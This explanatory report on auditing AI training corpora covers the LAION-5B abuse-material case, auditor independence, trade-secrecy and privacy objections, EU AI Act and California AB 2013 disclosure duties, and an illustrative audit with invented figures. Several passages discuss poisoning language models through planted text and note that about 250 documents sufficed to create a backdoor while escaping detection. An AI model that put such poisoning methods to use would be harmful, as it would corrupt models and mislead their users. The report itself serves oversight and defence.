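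How much abuse material remained is disputed. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Stanford had examined only a subset of the files, so thousands more instances were likely. LAION rejects such estimates and says that 2,236 is a strict upper bound. But that limit applies only to material that LAION's partners knew about and that still matched. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and at least 1,400 of them matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because an exact hash changes whenever a site resizes an image. LAION also used an automatic score and suspicious keywords to remove about 65 million links, which may have included some of the rest.

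LAION's more careful description of the new version is a good model for an audit report. In it, LAION states that the dataset is free of links to suspected material known to its partners as of July 2024, so readers know whose list it used and when.

No such list exists for most planted text, so opening a corpus would help less with detecting poisoning than it did here. People could still search the corpus for claims about subjects they know well.

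### Who pays, draws, holds the keys and publishes

If the developer pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to report favorably. The simplest remedy is for the buyer or a regulator to choose the auditor, even if the developer covers the cost. The fee should be fixed and paid in advance so it doesn't depend on the result.

The auditor should draw the sample, and only after the developer has committed to the corpus. If the developer worries that the auditor will pick embarrassing documents on purpose, both sides can agree on a formula that turns a future public lottery result into a list of document numbers. Neither side can then influence the draw, and anyone can repeat it later.

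The developer's signing key should belong to a team that doesn't run the pipeline. The auditor should keep the list of which documents in the readers' sample are hidden tests, and a separate copy of the corpus's Merkle root. If the audit takes place in a secure room, the developer controls access and can end the audit at any time, so the contract should let the auditor report that the developer ended it.

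The auditor also needs the right to publish the conclusion and its limits without the developer's approval. The developer can ask to remove trade secrets, as long as the published report marks each removal.

A fixed notice period before publication, such as 30 days, would give the developer time to act on the findings without giving it a veto. LAION complains that it learned of Stanford's findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. It argues that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. That seems right, and early notice matters even more for a backdoor, because publishing the trigger before the developer has fixed the model would let anyone use it.

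### Why developers refuse, and the replies

Trade secrecy is the objection that developers have argued most fully in court. The AI company xAI sued California over a disclosure law in December 2025, saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

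California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a selection of public pages can be valuable even if other people own every page. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that companies shouldn't decide what the public learns about their own products.

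Trade secrecy may be a reason not to publish a training corpus, but it is a poor reason to refuse a confidential audit in a secure room, because rivals learn nothing from one unless the auditor leaks. Secrecy also has some security value, since someone who knows exactly how a developer filters text can write text that passes the filter. That is another reason to audit the corpus in a secure room rather than publish it.

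Privacy is a better objection to wide access. Web corpora contain names, addresses and medical stories, and each additional reader intrudes further on the people described. A sample of a million documents would expose 0.01% of the invented corpus to a few people bound by confidentiality, and software can do much of the remaining work without showing anyone the text. Outside access can also protect privacy. While LAION was cleaning its dataset, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every link that matched.

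Developers say less about copyright, but a company that trained on books without permission has a reason not to give anyone a list of them. An auditor can reduce the company's legal exposure by reporting counts instead of titles. That won't fully reassure a developer, because a court might order the auditor to hand over working papers. Authors whose books were used would see this exposure as a benefit of the audit.

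LAION's experience gives developers one more reason to refuse independent access. Because LAION published its links, outsiders could find the illegal material among them, and LAION had to withdraw its dataset publicly. Outsiders could not have found the same links in a company's private corpus. Voluntary openness therefore penalises more transparent developers, which is an argument for requiring all developers to give some access.

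### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't require anyone to audit that content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form. The summary covers every stage of training and lists the large public datasets, the crawlers used and the periods of collection. Providers give the amount of each kind of data only as one of three very broad ranges, and they needn't disclose the exact mix.

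For scraped pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. This list may help a large publisher, but the 168 small sites in the pruning-sealant example, with three pages each, would probably not appear on it. For machine-written text, the provider has to name the general-purpose models that produced it if they are on the market. An auditor worried about inherited traits may find this the most useful part of the form.

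The Commission's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. It can order corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice rules out checking whether a provider used specific content, so even a compliant summary has not been verified in an auditor's sense.

Early compliance with the duty to publish training-content summaries was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. Many major providers had released updated models by then without publishing one. The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. Some of those providers may have published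 since.

The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations, including access to source code. The Commission could presumably use these powers to support a provenance audit, but they don't oblige a developer to have its data audited.

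Capacity is another limit. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Its first move was to send information requests to more than 30 companies after several hacking incidents, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A package of amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include the automatic logging described earlier, until 2 December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

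California's AB 2013 also requires only disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use have had to post a summary covering 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, size, collection dates, any cleaning, and any use of synthetic data. The law covers systems released since January 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair-competition law. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, which would give an auditor very little to check.

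The law remains in force while xAI challenges it. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily suspend enforcement against xAI, so neither outcome would settle the constitutional questions.

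The National Security Agency and its partners come closest to asking for verification, in the 2025 guidance described at the start. But the guidance is voluntary unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

### A model report on the invented corpus

This report uses the earlier figures for inherited documents and for readers' accuracy. The remaining results are invented.

*Provenance audit of a pretraining corpus of 10 billion documents*

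A prospective buyer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee in advance. The developer provided the pipeline log, the filter code and access to the full corpus in a secure room. It published a commitment to the corpus before training began and before the auditor drew any samples.

| Evidence of origin | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches an archived fetch | 9,218 million | 92% |
| Matches only the seller's own files | 95 million | 1% |
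| Machine-written, with only the developer's records | 400 million | 4% |
| Not traced | 287 million | 3% |

Software looked up all 9 billion web documents and matched 8.82 billion of them to Common Crawl by address, time and hash. The number of other traced documents, 398 million, is an estimate from samples of the inherited datasets. For about 5% of the corpus, therefore, the only evidence of origin is a statement from a seller or the developer.

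The auditor repeated the extraction, language and rule-based steps on 3,000 of the matched web pages, drawn at random. All 3,000 results agreed with the corpus and the log. At 95% confidence, fewer than one matched web page in 1,000 would disagree.

Readers examined one million documents drawn at random from the whole corpus and found no planted text. They caught 120 of the 200 test documents hidden in the sample. At that detection rate, the audit had a 95% chance of finding planted text if 50,000 documents in the corpus contained it, but a 1.5% chance if 250 did. These figures apply only to text that a reader can recognise from a single document.

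The auditor did not check:

- whether any model trained on this corpus, because the developer supplied no checkpoints
- whether sites sent the crawler different pages from those people saw
- whether many sites repeated one author's claims
- what data had trained the models that wrote the 400 million machine-written documents
- the post-training data, or the behaviour of any model

The auditor found no sign that anyone altered the traced documents after capture. If 50,000 or more documents contained recognisable planted text, the auditor would very probably have found some. The audit provides almost no evidence about amounts as small as 250 documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in published experiments. It does not certify that the corpus is free of poisoning.

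### The same audit, overclaimed

A marketing department might prefer this version: "Independent auditors verified all 10 billion documents and found no poisoned content. Cryptographic records trace our training data to its source, and our model is certified free of backdoors."

The first sentence combines two checks. Software looked up the origins of 9 billion web documents, and people read one million documents for planted text. "To its source" should read "to a crawler's copy", and that claim holds for only 92% of the corpus. Nobody tested the model, so there is no basis for certifying it.

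If the corpus contained 250 planted documents, this audit had a more than 98% chance of missing them, and the marketing department could still have published the same words. The contract should therefore require the developer to quote the auditor's conclusion in full or not at all.
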